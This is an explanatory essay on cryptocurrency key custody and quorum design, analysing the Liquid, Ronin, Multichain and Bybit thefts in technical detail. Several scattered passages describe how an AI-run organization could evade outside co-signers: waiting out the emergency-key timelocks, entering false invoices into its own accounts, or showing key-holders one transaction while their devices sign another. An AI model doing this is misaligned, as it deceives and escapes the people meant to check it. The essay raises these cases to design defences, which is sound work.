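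This "M-of-N" rule is weaker than a threshold signature in one respect, because the module holds the whole signing key and the cards only give access to it. Some owners require the cards for every signature. Others unlock the module once and leave it running for months so that a server can sign automatically. In that case, the cardholders have approved the use of the module but not any of the payments.

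### Setting up and certifying a module

Owners usually create an important key at a key ceremony, a scripted meeting in front of witnesses. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, streams its ceremonies on video and needs three of the seven cardholders assigned to a site. The details vary, but a ceremony for a new key might go as follows:

1. The participants agree on a written script and record who is in the room.
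2. They take the module out of its sealed bag, compare its serial number with the supplier's record and check the firmware version.
3. An administrator resets the module and sets up the roles. Each cardholder receives a card and chooses a PIN in private.
4. The module generates the key and displays a fingerprint of the public key, which everyone writes down.
5. The administrator copies the encrypted key to a backup module, and the cardholders test that they can unlock it.
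6. The module signs a test message, and someone verifies the signature on a separate computer.
7. The participants sign the log, seal the cards and take them to different safes.

The record gives people who were not there some reason to believe that nobody kept a copy of the key, but it can't show that different people still hold the cards a year later.

Buyers rely on certification to judge how a module works internally. The current American standard is FIPS 140-3, which NIST published in 2019. NIST set September 2026 as the end date for certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. Accredited laboratories test whether a module implements approved algorithms correctly, authenticates its users, protects keys as they enter and leave, checks itself for faults and resists physical attack. The standard has four levels, and Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering. Microsoft's *Enforcing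 trust and transparency* summarizes Level 3 as strong tamper resistance, isolation enforced by hardware and protection against key extraction.

A certificate covers specific hardware and firmware versions in a specific configuration. The laboratory does not test whether the owner gave all the cards to one person, whether the server sending requests is secure, or whether a payment is legitimate. A certified module may sign anything an authenticated caller submits. It often receives only a hash of the transaction, which does not reveal the recipient or amount.

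A module can offer more protection if it receives the whole transaction, computes the hash itself and tests the contents against rules in its firmware, as Liquid's modules do. An attacker who controls the system that calls the module must then satisfy those rules or change them.

### Liquid's fifteen modules

Liquid is a sidechain, a separate blockchain on which customers can use bitcoin under different rules. A customer sends bitcoin to an address that the Liquid Federation controls and receives the same amount of a token called L-BTC. To convert it back, someone destroys the L-BTC and the federation pays out the bitcoin, a process called a peg-out. The federation had 81 member companies in 2025, but only fifteen, the "functionaries", hold keys. Any eleven of them can add a block to Liquid's ledger or move the bitcoin, which is held in an ordinary Bitcoin multisig. The 2016 design required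 eight of eleven. Blockstream runs one functionary and, according to its *Liquid Recap and FAQ*, does not control the hardware of the others.

Each functionary has a server, which follows both blockchains, and a module attached to it through a limited connection. Liquid Network's *Technical Overview* says that the server never stores keys and that the module runs its own checks before signing. According to Blockstream's help pages, quoted in Sawinyh's *Liquid Network* (2026), the module signs only if the bitcoin is going back to the federation or to a whitelisted address. The functionaries also check that the matching amount of L-BTC has been destroyed. Changing the whitelist takes three days, so that honest members have time to notice an attacker who has taken over several functionaries and is trying to add an address.

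Members derive their addresses from keys on the whitelist, and the original scheme for doing this protects a member who loses one key to a thief. Each member has an online key p, for authorizing withdrawals, and an offline key q, for spending the money afterwards. In the toy arithmetic of the previous section, the public half of q = 3 is Q = 2³ = 8. To create an address, the member picks a number, such as v = 8, and computes W = 2⁸ ÷ Q = 3 ÷ 8, which is 9 modulo 23. The member can authorize W using only p and v, but spending from W requires its private key, v − q = 5. A thief who has stolen only p can also choose v and authorize an address, but without q cannot spend anything the federation sends there. The authorization is a ring signature, which proves that some member made it without revealing which one.

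With these rules, even someone who broke into eleven Liquid servers could not make the modules pay an unlisted address.

### Changing the firmware and the members

Anyone who can change the firmware can change those rules. Blockstream is Liquid's technical provider and develops Elements, the software Liquid's nodes run. It also planned the module updates in the 2020 episode described below. According to the Liquid Federation, members elect oversight, technology and membership boards each year, and the technology board reviews patches. The federation has published the functionary code, so outsiders can inspect it too. Someone has to press a physical button before a server accepts a remote connection to install an update. Updating a module's firmware requires access to the device itself.

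Blockstream therefore can't quietly send new firmware to fifteen modules, though the operators may still install whatever it gives them, as the Cosmos Hub validators did. The physical barriers also slow urgent repairs. Even a planned upgrade can disrupt the network. After one in 2021, the servers failed to agree on certain settings, and Cointelegraph's *Liquid network block production resumes following transaction processing issues* reports that transactions queued for about 22 hours.

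Liquid can replace functionaries through an upgrade called Dynamic Federations, or DynaFed. It puts the federation's settings in the block headers, so members can join or leave without splitting the network into incompatible versions. The federation must still move its bitcoin to a new address whenever the list of keys changes.

### The emergency keys

If five of the fifteen functionaries permanently lost their keys, the other ten could never produce the eleven signatures normally needed to move the bitcoin. Liquid therefore also lets a smaller group of emergency keys spend any coin that has not moved for a set period, which Sawinyh puts at 28 days. The functionaries must keep moving every coin back to their own address before this timelock expires, which restarts it.

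In June 2020 the functionaries renewed one coin, worth 870 bitcoins or about $8 million, after its timelock had expired. James Prestwich, founder of the blockchain company Summa, noticed the lapse and publicized it. Adam Back, Blockstream's chief executive, confirmed in *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue* (2020) that two of three emergency keys could have spent the coin and that Blockstream held all three, in offline storage around the world. He put the exposure at 40 minutes, while Prestwich, in CoinDesk's *Blockstream's Liquid Network Sent $8M in BTC Unsafely, Says Bitcoin Developer*, estimated about an hour. The timelock settings in the modules did not match those in the servers, so the functionaries sometimes renewed coins shortly after expiry instead of before it.

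Blockstream already knew about the fault. It had put off the firmware update early in the year, when Liquid held little bitcoin, and pandemic lockdowns then kept people away from the devices. Meanwhile, deposits grew from 100 bitcoins in December 2019 to more than 2,000. Back replied that the funds had remained secure because nobody had ever accessed the emergency keys. That may well be true, but under the 11-of-15 rule, customers were not supposed to have to trust one company's restraint.

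By 3 July, Blockstream had worked around the fault with new server software on four functionaries, which began renewing coins seven days before expiry. However, this meant the emergency keys could become usable seven days after a network failure instead of the intended fourteen. Back promised a permanent fix in the modules as part of DynaFed, which Liquid has since activated. DynaFed also allows the federation to reassign or disable the emergency keys and to lengthen the delay. Liquid's current documentation still describes three emergency keys and does not name their holders.

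Such a recovery path can greatly increase an attacker's chances. If, as in the five-key-holder example, an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each functionary, the chance of compromising eleven of the fifteen is about 1 in 180 billion. The attacker could instead keep five functionaries offline until the timelock expires and obtain two of the three emergency keys. At 5% for each functionary and each key, the chance of this is about 1 in 220,000, or about 1 in 33,000 if one company holds all three keys and counts as a single 5% target. Knocking a server offline is also easier than getting its module to sign, which is one reason Liquid hides the servers' locations behind the Tor anonymity network. In June 2020, two emergency keys would have been enough to move the 870 bitcoins, because no one needed to stop the network first.

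Liquid still needs some protection against lost keys. Giving the emergency keys to separate organizations would keep that protection and make the second quorum harder to capture. An AI-run organization should hold none of these keys, because with them it could wait for the timelock to expire while enough outside key-holders were offline.

### A valid request for 3,996 bitcoins

The attacker in September 2026 exploited a weakness in how Liquid checks hidden amounts, without using the functionaries' keys or the emergency keys. Liquid's ledger hides the size of each payment but lets nodes confirm that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs. Narula (2026) explains in *Liquid hack* that this test alone would accept a transaction that takes in 10 coins and pays out 4,010 and −4,000. The sender could then abandon the negative output and keep 4,000 coins created from nothing. Every output must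 therefore carry a range proof, which shows that its amount is not negative.

Checking these proofs is slow, so Elements keeps a list of the ones it has already accepted. Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack* infers from the later repair that the software labelled each entry by joining several values without marking the boundaries between them. Without boundaries, "12" followed by "3" looks the same as "1" followed by "23", so an output with a bad proof could share a label with a good one and skip the check. The attacker had published one valid proof 68 times over 14 hours, apparently to get it onto every node's list. The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026) says that the federation's report also traced the theft to the stored range-proof checks.

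At 13:53 UTC on 6 September, the attacker created about 4,000 L-BTC and began sending them to SideSwap, a federation member that handles withdrawals for the public. SideSwap requested the bitcoin at 14:06. By 14:29 at least eleven modules had signed, and SideSwap had passed on 3,996 bitcoins, worth about $320 million. The request met both of Liquid's conditions because SideSwap's address was on the whitelist and it had destroyed the matching L-BTC. The whitelist gave little protection because anyone could withdraw through SideSwap for a 0.1% fee.

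Narula argues that even 100,000 functionaries would not have meaningfully helped. Michael Folkson, a contributor to Bitcoin's main software, went further in Gizmodo's *Hackers Drain $320 Million From Bitcoin's Liquid Network*: "Whoever writes and pushes the 'if valid…' code can move the funds." This somewhat overstates the case, since the operators have to install that code and could refuse, but they would need to understand it well enough to find the fault.

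Having many functionaries might have protected the network if they had run different software. A node run by mempool.space, a blockchain data service, rejected the block that contained the false coins. Narula tentatively suggests that an attempted fix for another bug introduced the exploited one, and that older versions did not have it. But Bitquery says everyone was running the April release, which predates that fix. If Narula is right, five functionaries on an older version could have stopped the theft, because the other ten would have been one short of a quorum.

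A spending limit would have been simpler. A module that checks the amount before signing could have refused the transaction, although Sawinyh thinks a pause on unusually large withdrawals would have saved nothing because the loss came in a single transaction. The federation's wallet usually handled payments of a bitcoin or two. At a limit of 50 bitcoins a day, the attacker would have needed 80 days to take the same sum, and an outside researcher noticed the theft within four hours. SideSwap has since acknowledged that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals.

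The limit would work because it does not depend on the ledger being correct. A module that checks payments against someone else's records is only as reliable as those records. An AI-run organization that kept its own accounts could enter a false invoice, and outside modules that checked its payments against those accounts would find no discrepancy.

The attacker, who claimed to be a well-meaning hacker, returned 3,400 bitcoins the next day and later demanded a 10% bounty. Blockstream refused to pay it and covered the remaining gap of about 600 bitcoins. Liquid released the repaired software on 9 September and reopened to user transactions a day later. On 3 November the federation announced that bitcoin again fully backed every L-BTC. Withdrawals were slower to recover. *Liquid saldırı sonrası Bitcoin açığını kapattı*, an article on the Turkish news site Haberler, reports that SideSwap was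 paying customers from its own wallet, which it refilled by hand. The federation had resumed some semi-automated withdrawals by then and promised new safeguards and governance changes, but had not yet published the details.

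## Keys that only looked separate: Ronin and Multichain

Fifteen separate companies held Liquid's keys, and the attacker had to find a flaw in the ledger to get past them. Ronin and Multichain also announced high quorums, five of nine and eleven of twenty-one. Each ran a bridge, which holds assets on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another. But one company's systems could produce all five signatures Ronin required, and Multichain's team said all its servers were in one man's cloud account.

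### Ronin's fifth signature

The developer Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. Players brought in ether and USDC, a dollar-pegged token, through a bridge that kept the originals on Ethereum. Nine validators oversaw the bridge, and any five could approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the first disclosure of the theft, the company had chosen a threshold of five because some validators' machines kept falling behind the chain.

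The fifth signature came from a validator run by Axie DAO, which Fortune (2022) describes as a decentralized autonomous organization associated with the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had more players than it could handle and asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions. Axie DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist, which let the company sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody took Sky Mavis off the list.

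According to *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis's post-mortem on Ronin, the company's staff were under constant spear-phishing, or deceptive messages aimed at a particular person, and one of them fell victim. The attacker used that employee's access to enter the company's network and reach its four validators, then also obtained Axie DAO's signature through a server that handled the free transactions. On 23 March 2022 the attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC in two transactions, worth roughly $600 million in total. The FBI later attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking organization.

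Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed for six days, although both withdrawals were visible on Ethereum. The company had no proper system for tracking large outflows. It found the theft on 29 March, after a user complained that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

Sky Mavis's control of four keys multiplied the risk far more than the forgotten permission did. Suppose, as in the earlier example with five key-holders, that each target has an independent 5% chance of compromise. With nine separate validators, an attacker would reach five with a probability of about 0.003%. If Sky Mavis's four keys count as one target, the attacker needs only the company and any one of the other five validators, and the probability rises about 340-fold, to 1.1%. With the forgotten permission, the company alone is enough, and the probability rises a little over fourfold, to 5%.

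Still, the permission would have been much easier to fix. When a validator lets someone else request its signature, that party can use its vote for as long as the permission lasts. An expiry date would have ended the permission in December without anyone having to remember to revoke it. Limiting the permission to free transactions, with bridge withdrawals excluded, would have protected the bridge even during the busy weeks.

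### Ronin's new validators

On the day it discovered the theft, Sky Mavis paused the bridge and raised the threshold from five of nine to eight of nine. Two days later it replaced all its validators. By the April post-mortem, the network had 11 validators, and the company aimed to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100.

The small number of validators was only part of the problem, though Sky Mavis called it the root cause of the attack. The same intruder would have compromised a hundred validators on the company's own network. A larger set does make a high threshold practical, because the network can require many signatures and still tolerate a few absences. With nine validators at the 90% availability assumed in the earlier example, at least eight would be reachable only 77% of the time, compared with 99.9% for at least five.

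The new validators' identities therefore matter more than their number. BitPinas' *Who are the 5 New Axie Infinity Ronin Validators?* names them as Delphi, Animoca Brands, Dialectic, Nansen and Stable Node. Animoca Brands and Dialectic also took part in the $150 million funding round that Sky Mavis announced on 6 April to help repay its users. An investor has good reason to stop a theft from the company but may be less willing to refuse a transfer the company wants.

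Sky Mavis also planned to require human approval for withdrawals as large as the stolen ones. It commissioned outside audits and scheduled the bridge's reopening for 28 June 2022.

### Multichain's servers

The Multichain bridge connected more than 80 blockchains. Its nodes signed jointly using GG20, one of the protocols with the BitForge flaws. Before the bridge collapsed, Lavi_54 and dabar_90 examined it in *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment* for LlamaRisk, a group that assesses risks for the exchange Curve. They concluded that no single entity could take users' money, because a theft would require 11 of the 21 nodes.

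Multichain claimed that different organizations, institutions and individuals ran the nodes, but many of the operators belonged to its own team. The network had also moved customers' DAI, another dollar-pegged token, out of the accounts that were supposed to hold it, without asking the customers. From this, Lavi_54 and dabar_90 inferred that the team had a strong influence over the nodes, but still thought a theft highly unlikely, partly because the team's members were publicly known and partly because they believed the team could not reach eleven on its own.

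The team gave a very different account in a July 2023 statement, posted on the website of the exchange Binance. Chinese police had taken the chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May. The team contacted the node operators and learned that someone had revoked their access to the servers. All the node servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could access, and the police had confiscated his computers, phones and hardware wallets.

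The statement continues with these events:

| Date in 2023 | Event, according to the team |
|---|---|
| 30 May | The team announces that it cannot reach Zhaojun |
| 4 June | His family logs in to the cloud platform with information from his home computer, and later lets engineers use that computer for repairs |
| 7 July | Someone moves customers' assets to unknown addresses; Zhaojun's sister finds a login from the city of Kunming |
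| 9 July | The sister moves the remaining assets in one pool to addresses she controls, to protect them |
| 13 July | Police detain the sister |

The sister's transfer is the most revealing event, if the team's account is accurate. She was not a node operator, yet she moved customers' money without help from eleven people who were. The team did not explain how she, or whoever logged in from Kunming, produced valid signatures. But the owner of a cloud account can usually copy its servers' disks or reset their passwords, and either could have given access to the key shares without any failure in the mathematics of GG20.

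The single account that let one person move everything also made the bridge depend on that person being free to log in. Payments on some routes stopped in May because the engineers could not reach the servers to make repairs.

### The evidence on Multichain

The July transfers are public record. More than $127 million left the bridge on 7 July, and International Business Times' *MultiChain Halts Operations, Details CEO's Disappearance And Fund Transfers* reports a further $103 million the following Tuesday. The team dates the sister's transfer two days before that Tuesday, so it is unclear whether the two transfers are the same.

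The explanation of who made the transfers, and how, rests on the team's word. The team had an obvious interest in blaming a man who could not reply. But it had admitted in late May, before any money disappeared, that it could not get into the servers without him. Blockworks took that admission as a sign that only the chief executive had the necessary permissions. The early date makes the team's later statement more believable, though it does not show who used the account in July.

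A Singapore judgment against Multichain does not independently confirm that its chief executive had ultimate control of the assets. The Fantom Foundation, whose blockchain relied heavily on Multichain, sued over its losses and won by default in January 2024 because Multichain did not take part. The judge who assessed the damages, Mohamed Faizal (2024), in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*, awarded about $2.19 million. He recorded Fantom's position that the chief executive had this control, contrary to the promise in Multichain's user agreement that no one person could control the bridge. Fantom Foundation's own announcement lists this passage among the court's "determinations", but Mohamed Faizal wrote that the facts were "primarily as asserted by the Claimant" and that he was making no finding on their merits. Fantom's claim in turn relied on Multichain's public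 post.

According to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025), Multichain's liquidators are trying to recover $63 million in stolen USDC, and in October 2025 a New York bankruptcy court ordered Circle, which issues the token, to keep three wallets frozen. Circle can freeze the wallets without signatures from Multichain's nodes because it controls the token itself.

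### Counting parties instead of keys

The number of signatures a transfer needs is its nominal threshold. The effective threshold is the smallest number of distinct parties that can produce those signatures between them. To find it, an assessor can ask the following about each key:

- Who administers the machine that holds it?
- Who owns the cloud account or the building where the machine runs?
- Who employs the operator?
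- Who can legally direct or replace the operator?
- Who else has permission to request a signature?

Each answer names a party that can reach that key. If R(p) is the set of keys party p can reach, the effective threshold is the smallest number of parties whose sets together contain at least t keys.

The assessor needs to combine the answers, because an attacker can exploit more than one kind of shared control. Imagine a 4-of-7 quorum in which one company employs the holders of keys 1 and 2, while keys 3 and 4 sit in one cloud account that belongs to someone else. The keys are otherwise separate. If the assessor counts only by employer, signing takes three parties, the company and two other key-holders. Counting only by cloud account also gives three. But the company and the owner of the cloud account can reach four keys together, so the effective threshold is two.

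| Case | Nominal threshold | Smallest known group | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, without the leftover permission | 5 of 9 | Sky Mavis and one other validator | 2 |
| Ronin on 23 March 2022 | 5 of 9 | Sky Mavis | 1 |
| Ronin after the first change | 8 of 9 | Sky Mavis and four other validators | 5 |
| Multichain in 2023 | 11 of 21 | The owner of the cloud account | 1, if the team's account is true |

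The third row assumes that Sky Mavis kept four keys and could no longer use Axie DAO's. All these figures are upper limits, because an undiscovered connection can only lower them. For example, if three of the four other validators in that row had shared an owner, the effective threshold would have been three.

A low count is not always a mistake. An abstract for a threshold-cryptography workshop at NIST (2020) calls control over the individual components "fundamental but often ignored", and one of its two examples is an enterprise that owns every node. This setup can still protect the enterprise against a thief who breaks into one machine, as long as that machine doesn't give access to the others. It doesn't protect customers from the enterprise itself, and the same would be true of an AI-run organization that owned its co-signers' servers. The count also doesn't reflect the risks from software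 shared by otherwise separate parties, as at Chainflip, or from attackers who patiently deceive several independent signers in turn.

### Checking from outside

Anyone could read Ronin's threshold and see which keys had approved a withdrawal. After the theft, Sky Mavis matched the signatures to the five validators it suspected. But the ledger did not show that one company ran four of them, and the allowlist was a server setting that no outsider could have seen.

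Multichain revealed even less. L2BEAT's *Multichain*, a page from a group that tracks the risks of blockchain systems, lists the signing network on Ethereum as a single account that could reach the bridge's pools and decide who could issue its tokens. As with any threshold signature, nobody could confirm from the ledger that a quorum had signed. Multichain published a list of its nodes and a dashboard of their status, but one person can own all twenty-one working nodes. The best public evidence was the network's behaviour. Observers had noticed the DAI leaving its accounts months before the collapse, which was a reason to ask who had ordered the transfers.

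Some networks now let outsiders inspect more of this. According to NEAR One's *NEAR MPC*, anyone can read the current threshold of the NEAR blockchain's signing network from a program on the chain, and a public page lists the operators. The network also uses Intel TDX, a processor feature that encrypts a program's memory and can produce a signed record of which program is running (attestation). TDX can keep the owner of a cloud account from reading the key shares in a server's memory, which might have made a real difference at Multichain, but it can't show who rents the server, who employs the operator or who is allowed to install the next version of the program.

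To answer those questions, someone has to inspect contracts, company records, cloud accounts and lists of permissions, and repeat the work when they change. They also have to choose the right test. If an auditor had asked Multichain's operators to log in to their servers in April 2023, they presumably could have, because their access still worked. The auditor would have had to ask who could take that access away. At Ronin, a harmless request from Sky Mavis's server to Axie DAO's validator would have been a sufficient test. If the validator had signed it in January 2022, both organizations would have known that the permission was still open, more than two months before the theft.

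## Signers shown a false transaction: Bybit

A quorum can fail even when every key-holder guards a separate key and no outsider can request a signature. On 21 February 2025, three key-holders at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked on their screens like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. The transaction they signed gave thieves control of a wallet holding about $1.5 billion in ether and related tokens, in the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time. The thieves did this without stealing any keys, by changing a file on the website where the key-holders read their transactions.

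### How a Safe wallet works

Bybit kept the ether in a Safe, a widely used multisig for Ethereum. A Safe is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain with its own address, assets and data, and it has no private key. According to the Safe Foundation's documentation, each wallet relies on two contracts. The smaller contract, the proxy, holds the assets and stores the list of key-holders and the threshold. The larger, the implementation, contains the code that checks signatures and makes payments. Many wallets share one implementation, which makes a new wallet cheap to create. Each proxy stores the implementation's address and runs whatever code is there.

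A transfer usually goes as follows:

1. A key-holder proposes a transaction on Safe's website. Its main fields are the recipient, the amount of ether, any instructions for the recipient's program, and the type of operation.
2. The website computes a hash of these fields, the wallet's address and a serial number that prevents anyone from using the signatures twice. The key-holder signs the hash on a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the private key.
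3. Safe's server stores the proposal and shows it to the other key-holders, who sign the same hash.
4. Once there are enough signatures, anyone can submit the transaction. The wallet recomputes the hash, checks that each signature comes from a current key-holder, and executes the transaction if the signatures reach the threshold.

Everything before the submission happens on ordinary computers, which the wallet's code cannot check.

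The type of operation is either 0 or 1. With 0, an ordinary call, the wallet sends ether or instructions to another contract, which runs its own code on its own data. With 1, a "delegatecall", the wallet runs the other contract's code on the wallet's data. This has legitimate uses, such as running a helper contract that lets key-holders approve a batch of payments together. The proxy also uses a delegatecall to run the implementation.

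Borrowed code is dangerous because it can change anything the wallet stores. A contract keeps its data in numbered slots, and BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) explains that slot 0 of Bybit's proxy held the address of the implementation, while slot 4 held the signature threshold of 3. If borrowed code writes a different address into slot 0, the wallet runs the code at that address from then on, and it still requires three signatures only if the new code includes that requirement.

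### The theft of 21 February

The attack began at Safe, where a developer downloaded a project posing as a stock-investing simulator on 4 February and attackers gained access to the developer's laptop. Safe and the security firm Mandiant found that the attackers hijacked the developer's open sessions on Amazon's cloud service, which let them avoid its multi-factor login, and timed their activity to match the developer's working hours (The Hacker News, *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist*, 2025). The FBI blamed Lazarus Group, which it had also blamed for the Ronin theft.

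On 18 February the attackers put two contracts on Ethereum. The overwriter's only function wrote an address into slot 0, and the sweeper could send out everything a wallet held. The next day they replaced one of the JavaScript files that Safe's website used to build transactions. Two security firms, Verichains and Sygnia, investigated the theft together. Verichains's report, quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025), puts the replacement at 15:29 UTC. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), Sygnia found that the altered code acted only on transactions from two addresses, Bybit's wallet and one that probably belonged to the attackers.

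*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), written for the security company NCC Group, examines the altered code. When a Bybit key-holder agreed to sign, the code saved a copy of the real transaction, changed the transaction's fields and sent the changed version to the signing device. It then restored the real fields and kept the signature. The table compares the two versions, assuming the real transaction was a plain transfer of ether, as Bybit's usually were.

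| Field | On Safe's page | Sent to the signing device |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Another Bybit wallet | The overwriter |
| Amount of ether | The amount of the transfer | 0 |
| Instructions | None | "transfer", with the sweeper's address |
| Operation | 0 (ordinary call) | 1 (delegatecall) |

The overwriter's function had the same name and format as the standard function for sending tokens. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* describes this as a deliberate disguise, because an instruction called "upgrade" might have raised suspicion. The substituted values were the same each time, so all three key-holders signed the same hash and the attackers could combine their signatures.

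The attackers submitted the transaction at 14:13 UTC on 21 February. Safe's implementation correctly accepted the three signatures and ran the overwriter, which pointed slot 0 to the sweeper. Slot 4 still contained the signature threshold of 3, but the new code ignored it. In five more transactions, none of which needed a key-holder's signature, the attackers took about 401,347 ether, 90,375 stETH, 15,000 cmETH, 8,000 mETH and 90 USDT. stETH, cmETH and mETH represent ether that its owners have deposited to earn rewards, and USDT is pegged to the dollar. Estimates of the total range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion. Two minutes after taking control of the wallet, the attackers put clean files back on Safe's server.

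### One page for every key-holder

On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had infected several key-holders' computers. This was a reasonable guess, because thieves had stolen about $230 million from the exchange WazirX in July 2024 and about $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital that October by using malware to falsify what key-holders saw. But Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit. It found the altered file in the browser data of every machine that had started or signed the transaction. The attackers had changed that one file at Safe, so they did not need to break into three computers.

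Bankless reports that Bybit's wallet had six key-holders. Even if all six had been required to sign, the same file would have made the website change the transaction for each of them. Asking who employs the key-holders and who runs their machines, as at Ronin and Multichain, would not have exposed this problem. An assessor also has to ask who controls what each key-holder reads before signing. At Bybit, Safe controlled this for every key, and so did anyone able to change a file on Safe's server.

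Adding key-holders does make it more likely that someone will notice a false transaction, but one good independent check can help more than three extra signatures. As an invented example, suppose each key-holder has an independent 10% chance of spotting a discrepancy on the signing device, and anyone who spots one warns the others. The attack would get past three key-holders 73% of the time and six 53% of the time. If one of the three instead uses a separate check that catches the change 90% of the time, the attack would succeed only about 8% of the time.

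Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last of the three to sign. According to CertiK, he said he had used the genuine Safe address and that the transfer on the page looked correct, but that he had not checked the data on his Ledger hardware wallet before approving it. Security specialists call this "blind signing", approving data that the signer cannot read or does not try to read.

It's hard to know whether looking carefully at the device would have helped. Some devices show only a hash. Others support EIP-712, an Ethereum standard for structured messages, and can list the fields, so a key-holder could have seen an unfamiliar recipient and operation type 1, a delegatecall. But Rivas and colleagues point out that Bybit had legitimately approved a similar delegatecall on 14 January to move mETH. Even if the device decoded the instructions, the most readable part would have been the word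 "transfer", and the device could not show what the instructions would do because that depended on the overwriter's code.

### Safe, Bybit and the question of blame

On the evening of the theft, Safe said its logs showed no unauthorized access to its infrastructure. In *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}*, the security researcher adnanthekhan (2025) called the denial premature, since a company that fails to detect an intruder will also find nothing in its logs. Five days after the theft, Bybit published the investigators' interim findings, which traced the attack to Safe's cloud storage. Safe then confirmed that attackers had compromised a developer's machine, but maintained that its website code and smart contracts were unaffected.

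Safe was right about the contracts, which had correctly executed a transaction with three valid signatures. But its later investigation with Mandiant contradicted its claim about the website, finding that attackers had injected malicious JavaScript into the site for two days. Alongside these claims, Safe had described the difficulty of checking a transaction before signing as an industry-wide problem, which spread the blame further. Changpeng Zhao, the former chief executive of Binance, called Safe's first explanation vague. He also asked whether Bybit's key-holders had signed blindly or had failed to check their devices properly.

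Sygnia's finding clears Bybit's computers, and Safe was responsible for serving the false page. But Bybit was responsible for letting its key-holders rely on that page alone when they moved money out of such a large wallet. Rivas and colleagues also criticize Bybit's choice of wallet, because a simpler contract made only for transfers would not have needed delegatecalls and would have produced more readable requests. Bybit borrowed money to cover the shortfall and told customers that the theft would not affect them.

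### Checking on a second system

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends that key-holders recompute the transaction's hash with a separate program on another secure computer and compare it, character by character, with the hash on the signing device. A mismatch means the device is about to sign a different transaction.

This would probably have worked at Bybit. Rivas and colleagues infer from the altered code that Safe's server kept the real transaction alongside a signature for the false one. A program that took its data from the server would have computed the hash of the real transaction, which would not have matched the hash on the device. But if the attackers had also stored the false transaction on the server, the two hashes would have matched because both came from the same false data. The second system must therefore also decode the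 transaction into readable fields, and the key-holder must compare those with a payment instruction from another source, such as a phone call with the person who ordered the payment.

People also tend to check only part of a 64-character hash. If a key-holder compares only the first four and last four characters, an attacker needs about four billion attempts to find a false transaction that matches, which is feasible on one computer. The overwriter did not use the amount in its instructions, so the attackers could have varied that number freely to get a new hash each time. A program that compares the full hashes would avoid this problem, as long as it does not run on a computer the attacker controls.

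Separation matters for simulations too. A simulator runs a transaction on a copy of the blockchain to predict its effects. CertiK reports that at Radiant, neither the key-holders' review of the page nor a simulation revealed the false transaction. Presumably the malware sent the simulator the harmless version.

Safe has since rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its credentials. On 26 February 2025, it began attaching signed records to its software releases to show where they came from. Its server now rejects a proposed transaction if the signature does not match the data, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed this by testing it. With this check in place, Bybit's attackers would have had to store the false transaction openly, where a second system could have decoded it.

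In November 2025 Safe introduced Safe Shield, which translates transactions into readable text, simulates them and warns about unfamiliar addresses. According to Safe's help pages, the results appear on the transaction screen, colour-coded by risk. This can help signers spot a malicious recipient if nobody has tampered with Safe's page. It offers much less protection against a repeat of the Bybit theft, because an attacker who can change the page can also change the warnings on it.

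An AI-run organization could easily exploit the same weakness if it built the page on which outside key-holders review its payments. It could show them one transaction and send another to their devices without breaking into anything. To detect this, the key-holders would need a decoder from another supplier, running on machines the organization does not administer.

### Readable screens on signing devices

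A signing device is a good place to show a transaction because its screen does not depend on the website. Under "clear signing", the device shows a sentence such as "Send 100 USDC to this address" instead of raw data. Ledger, which introduced the idea in 2023, turned it into a standard called ERC-7730. For each contract, someone writes a descriptor, a file specifying how wallets should describe the contract's functions in words. Unchained explains that a companion standard, ERC-8176, lets independent reviewers vouch for a descriptor, and that each wallet maker decides which reviewers to trust.

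On 12 May 2026 Ledger handed control of the standard to the Ethereum Foundation, which now hosts the public registry of descriptors. Ledger lists fellow hardware wallet maker Trezor and the software wallet MetaMask among the other companies involved. At the launch, wallet makers had no deadline to adopt the standard, according to Coin Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Launches “Clear Signing” Standard to Replace Unreadable Transaction Approvals*.

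Clear signing might have stopped the theft from Bybit, but only if the key-holders had refused to sign anything their devices could not translate. The overwriter was three days old and was unlikely to have a reviewed descriptor, so the device would have had to refuse the transaction or show raw data. Clear signing would not have protected a key-holder who regularly approves raw data because new contracts often lack descriptors. A Safe transaction also contains one instruction inside another, and the device has to translate both. EIP-712 alone translates only the outer one, which Rivas and colleagues consider a major shortcoming.

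Descriptors can also mislead. Catenaa reports that the ERC-7730 specification warns of "registry poisoning", in which someone plants a false entry, and that a well-formed descriptor can still give a wrong impression. If every key-holder's device uses the same registry and trusts the same reviewers, one bad descriptor could put the same false sentence on all their screens. Using different brands of device would help only if their makers relied on different reviewers.

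### Rules in the wallet's own code

A wallet can reject some transactions regardless of what the key-holders have seen. Trail of Bits recommends disabling delegatecalls or designing the contracts so that a signature is valid for only one implementation. Banning delegatecalls would have blocked the transaction that emptied Bybit's wallet. A ban is less convenient because batches of payments use delegatecalls, but an owner could allow a few known helper contracts and block the rest.

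The ban would not have protected the ether from a different false transaction. The altered website could have replaced the recipient of an ordinary transfer with the attackers' address and raised the amount to the wallet's full balance. It could also have proposed an ordinary call that added a new key-holder and lowered the threshold to one. Signers who checked their devices could have recognized either of these more easily than the transaction the attackers used.

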